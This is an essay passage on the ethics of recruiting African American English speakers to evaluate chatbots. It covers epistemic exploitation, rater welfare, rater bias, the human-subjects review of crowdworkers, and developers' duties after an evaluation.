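Evaluation also burdens the speakers. Berenstain uses the term "epistemic exploitation" for privileged people compelling marginalised people to educate them about oppression. The work is unpaid, tiring and often unacknowledged, and it takes time from other things. Refusing is also risky. In one of Berenstain's examples, a stranger touches a Black woman's hair, and a white acquaintance asks why she was "so rude" in objecting. If she declines to explain, she risks looking angry and oversensitive. People who do explain are often doubted, and then have to answer the doubts as well.

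An employee who speaks AAE may find it harder to refuse evaluation work than a paid rater, who can close the browser tab. Colleagues may ask the employee to "just check" a chatbot's replies on top of their own job, and then ask whether the phrase that bothered them is really so bad. Members of a well-known advisory board may answer the same questions for one company after another. Berenstain cites the argument that treating someone as a spokesperson for their group can be an injustice, even though it gives them extra credibility, because the job of educating everyone then falls to them.

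Radi describes a harder case, in which the project will go ahead whether or not the community helps. Suppose an institution is designing a badly worded survey of trans people. Trans activists can either stay out and live with the bad data, or do unpaid work for which the institution's staff receive the salary and the credit. Radi calls this "epistemic extortion". AAE speakers would face the same choice if a company had already decided to launch a voice that speaks AAE.

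Leaving speakers alone would usually be worse than consulting them, because the developer's own staff would then decide what counts as mockery and speakers would live with the result. Sign language research, where hearing people have mostly made the decisions, is one example. Neal (2018), in *Epistemic Entrapment*, agrees with Berenstain about which ways of asking to avoid but thinks Berenstain's account creates new barriers. According to Radi's summary, Neal thinks the real wrong is denying people a way out of the conversation. Berenstain also accepts that people can freely choose to teach others about their oppression.

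A request to evaluate the system is fair only if people can refuse it or quit without losing anything. *The Consensus Trap* asks platforms to ensure that turning down a project does not lower a worker's rating or cost them future jobs. In Radi's case, speakers also need the power to change or stop the project, because it affects even those who refuse or quit. Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *ETHICS WHITEPAPER*, advise developers to identify the people affected before development begins, so that those people can object to the technology itself and not only give feedback on it.

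Developers should also read the published research before they question speakers. Linguists have described the habitual "be" for decades, so no speaker should have to explain it to an engineer. Developers can ask speakers only what published work does not answer, pay them for written explanations as well as scores, and keep the answers so that the next team does not have to ask again. They can reasonably ask why a reply offended someone, but they should not demand proof that it did.

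### Mocking text and misplaced blame

Raters read bad outputs so that users will not have to. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) cites a project in which people who labelled broadcast news reported feeling overwhelmed and having nightmares about the task. Dialect raters may also read text that insults them personally. In one of Sandoval and colleagues' examples, Llama continued a person's talk about a school and a rental house with "tough neighborhoods", the beauty of "the struggle" and coming from nothing. A rater strongly agreed that this sounded like mockery.

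Sandoval and colleagues did not believe their participants faced any meaningful risk. That seems reasonable for people who each read about eight exchanges, but less so for someone who looks for a chatbot's worst replies all day. The developer should describe the material in advance, let raters skip any item without losing pay, and limit how much of it each person sees.

It can also avoid leaving people alone with the material. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) studies Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds data for online safety with people who have experienced or worked against abuse. For one project, 23 contributors wrote Hindi prompts about hate and sexual crimes to test language models. They worked in small groups in six 90-minute workshops, where they could discuss the prompts and build on one another's ideas.

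Raters may also get the blame if the product fails. When a chatbot insults someone, the company can reply that AAE speakers tested it, even though they saw only a small sample, perhaps from an earlier version, and had no power over the release. The company should state publicly which version the raters judged, what it asked them and who decided to release the product. It should not publish the raters' names without their consent.

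### What can distort raters' judgments

Raters who depend on a developer for work have a reason to please it. Díaz and colleagues report that workers often see the customer as better informed and try to judge as the customer would. On some platforms, customers can block workers who give them feedback. A rater who wants the next job may keep an objection to themselves. As with paid advisers, an independent organisation can reduce this problem by handling the payments, and it can also keep the raters' names from the developer. Some of the problem remains if the developer funds that organisation.

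Authors who rate their own system, as some apparently did in Painter and colleagues' study, have a more direct interest in the result. But a research team without any speakers, like Sandoval and colleagues', may ask the wrong questions or misread the answers. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* had two speakers on its team, but none of the team's faculty members was Black or spoke the dialect, which matters because senior researchers usually make the final decisions. Speakers on the team should help write the questions and interpret the results, and speakers from outside should do the rating.

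Raters may also have learned prejudice against their own dialect at school. One AAE speaker in *Not Like Us, Hunty* said the standard agent sounded intelligent, while the other "sounds like they don't know how to speak proper English". Only 1.6% of the AAE speakers' comments called the dialect improper, though more of them may have thought so without writing it.

A low score for a system that uses AAE can have different causes, so developers should neither ignore it nor treat it as proof that AAE does not belong in products. The rater may look down on AAE, or may know from experience that employers punish people for using it. Developers can learn more by asking the same rater about a human doctor or bank clerk who speaks AAE. If the rater objects to the human too, the objection is to the dialect in that setting; otherwise, it is probably to the machine. In either case, developers should respect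 what raters want for themselves, but because raters may have absorbed stigma against AAE, their answers are weaker evidence about what would suit other speakers.

Speakers also judge whether others use the dialect correctly. A rater who says "nobody talks like that" about machine-generated text may be right, or may never have met people from the region or generation that does. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* covers only Los Angeles, but it points out that AAE includes many dialects, which vary by region, gender and migration history, and that some people who use it are not Black.

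A developer can reduce the damage by giving more weight to a rater who recognizes an expression than to one who doesn't. If one fluent speaker from Detroit has heard an expression at home all their life, it exists, even if nine speakers from Atlanta have never heard it. The nine can still say that it would sound odd in Atlanta. The developer should not let raters vote on whether another rater is a real speaker, because everyone else would then be judged by the majority's variety.

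### Workers or research subjects

The rules that protect raters depend on whether they count as workers or as research subjects. In the United States, institutions that take federal research money must follow the Common Rule, a set of regulations that requires ethics review for research on human subjects. It defines a human subject as a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains information, for example by interacting with them, and uses it.

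In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022), Kaushik, Lipton and London distinguish information about a person from information that merely comes from them. When researchers label sentences themselves, nobody regards them as subjects of their own study. Kaushik and colleagues reason that someone hired for the same task should not become a subject either, so they see many raters as extra members of the research team.

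Shmueli and colleagues think the line is less clear. Judging a text can reveal a rater's values and background, and platforms record how long each person took. University ethics boards also disagree. Guidance from the University of Washington (quoted by Shmueli and colleagues) says that asking people for their opinions usually produces information about them. Whittier College's board (quoted by Kaushik and colleagues) says that interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not produce information about the students.

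A dialect evaluation usually asks raters about both the dialect and themselves. A linguist on the team could answer "Is this 'be' habitual?" in a rater's place, but no colleague can answer for the rater whether "I would be offended if a chatbot said this" is true. So even on Kaushik and colleagues' test, raters who respond to that statement are probably research subjects, and a university team that wants to include it should go to its ethics board.

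*Not Like Us, Hunty* is a clearer case, because it measured how often participants relied on each agent. The researchers told participants that good decisions would earn them points, but never calculated any. An independent board should consider even a harmless deception like this. Carnegie Mellon's board gave the study "exempt" status, a category for low-risk research that does not need full review.

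Both papers stress that researchers cannot grant themselves this exemption, and Shmueli and colleagues add that paying people does not remove the need for review. Among papers at three leading conferences between 2015 and 2020, they found 703 that used crowdworkers. Payment came up in 122 of these and ethics review in only 14, though some of the others may have had a review without reporting it.

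An ethics board reviews how researchers recruit people, obtain their consent, limit the risks to them and protect their privacy. It does not decide whether the product would be good for AAE speakers. Under the Common Rule, the board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the study's risks. A company therefore cannot cite a university's approval of the evaluation as approval of the chatbot.

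Kaushik and colleagues want employment and workplace safety rules to protect raters who are not research subjects. But American law does not count crowdworkers as employees. Most tests that companies run on their own products also fall outside the Common Rule, the federal policy that protects research subjects, so a company's raters may have neither kind of protection.

Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole that lets research avoid a review it should have. One team could collect ratings, analyse only the texts and publish the ratings under anonymous numbers. A second team could then study which raters took offence, without dealing with them. Perhaps neither study would need a review, although a single study that did both would. Researchers have already done something similar by training software on published datasets to predict which worker had written a text. Kaushik and colleagues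 would close the loophole by requiring a review whenever researchers collect such data and plan to release it. They also want review boards to consider a series of related studies as a whole.

Identifying evaluators only by number may not keep them anonymous. Shmueli and colleagues warn that searching the web for an Amazon Mechanical Turk worker's ID could reveal the person's product reviews and, through them, their name. A developer should replace these IDs before storing any ratings.

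Shmueli and colleagues worry that sending every study to a review board would put universities at a disadvantage to companies. A developer can act before lawyers settle the question, by paying raters as workers and also giving them the clear information, privacy and freedom to stop that research subjects have.

### When speakers disagree

Majority rule suits decisions that need one answer for everyone and do little harm to those outvoted, such as which of two common spellings a transcript shows first. It works badly for deciding what is offensive, because the same minority could lose every vote.

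A veto would protect that minority. It is easy to justify for a single phrase or voice, since removing one has little effect on other users. A veto over a whole product is harder to defend, because it takes the product away from speakers who want it, and somebody has to decide who is harmed most.

User choice avoids much of this conflict, and many of Sandoval and colleagues' respondents wanted it. It works when the choice affects only the person making it. With a setting, the participants in *Not Like Us, Hunty* who enjoyed the AAE agent could turn it on, and others could leave it off. But one participant disliked the idea of AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". A setting can't meet that objection because it concerns who makes the product.

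Anyone can change a dialect setting, including people who want to make fun of Black speech. If the company checked users' race or dialect first, it would collect sensitive data and decide who counts as a speaker. A better solution is to let users choose how the assistant talks to them, while giving speakers a veto over voices and phrases the company uses in advertising or offers for public posts.

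Speakers should help choose the method in advance, as they should when design priorities compete. At Tattle, the staff chose hate as the first topic for the Hindi test prompts, and the second was chosen collectively. This kind of discussion brings out reasons that a vote would miss, but confident participants can dominate it, so people should also be able to answer in private.

### Duties after the evaluation

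Raters have given the developer knowledge it could not get elsewhere, but they seldom have much influence over how it is used. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), a case study of workshops that share decisions with annotators, observes that annotators generally have little control over the process. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that repairing data work means changing who is accountable to whom, starting with the people AI systems harm most. Even Tattle, which was committed to this, was still working out what rights contributors should have over their contributions and whose views should shape the data.

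A developer should at least tell raters what it found. It should send them a short summary in plain language before it publishes anything, with enough time for them to point out mistakes. It should also publish the summary, because the results concern speakers who never took part. If raters had to interpret unclear instructions, the developer should record how they did so, as *The Consensus Trap* recommends, so that later users of the data can see where a score came from.

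Raters should be free to disagree in public. Díaz and colleagues note that people who review disturbing content often have to sign agreements not to discuss it. A developer may need to keep a product secret before its release, but afterward it has no good reason to hide what speakers thought of the product. It can publish a statement by those who objected, in their own words, beside the average scores.

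The developer should also act on what it learns. If objections exceed the limit it set before the test, it should hold back the release. It should answer each serious objection in writing, even if it rejects the objection. Otherwise, it has used speakers' time to collect evidence it was free to ignore.

These duties grow with how much people have contributed. Someone who rated eight replies should receive fair pay, the results and an honest account of how the company used their answers. A group that has tested successive versions for years has a stronger claim to share in the decision about whether to release the product. If the company releases it against the group's advice, the company should say so in the announcement.
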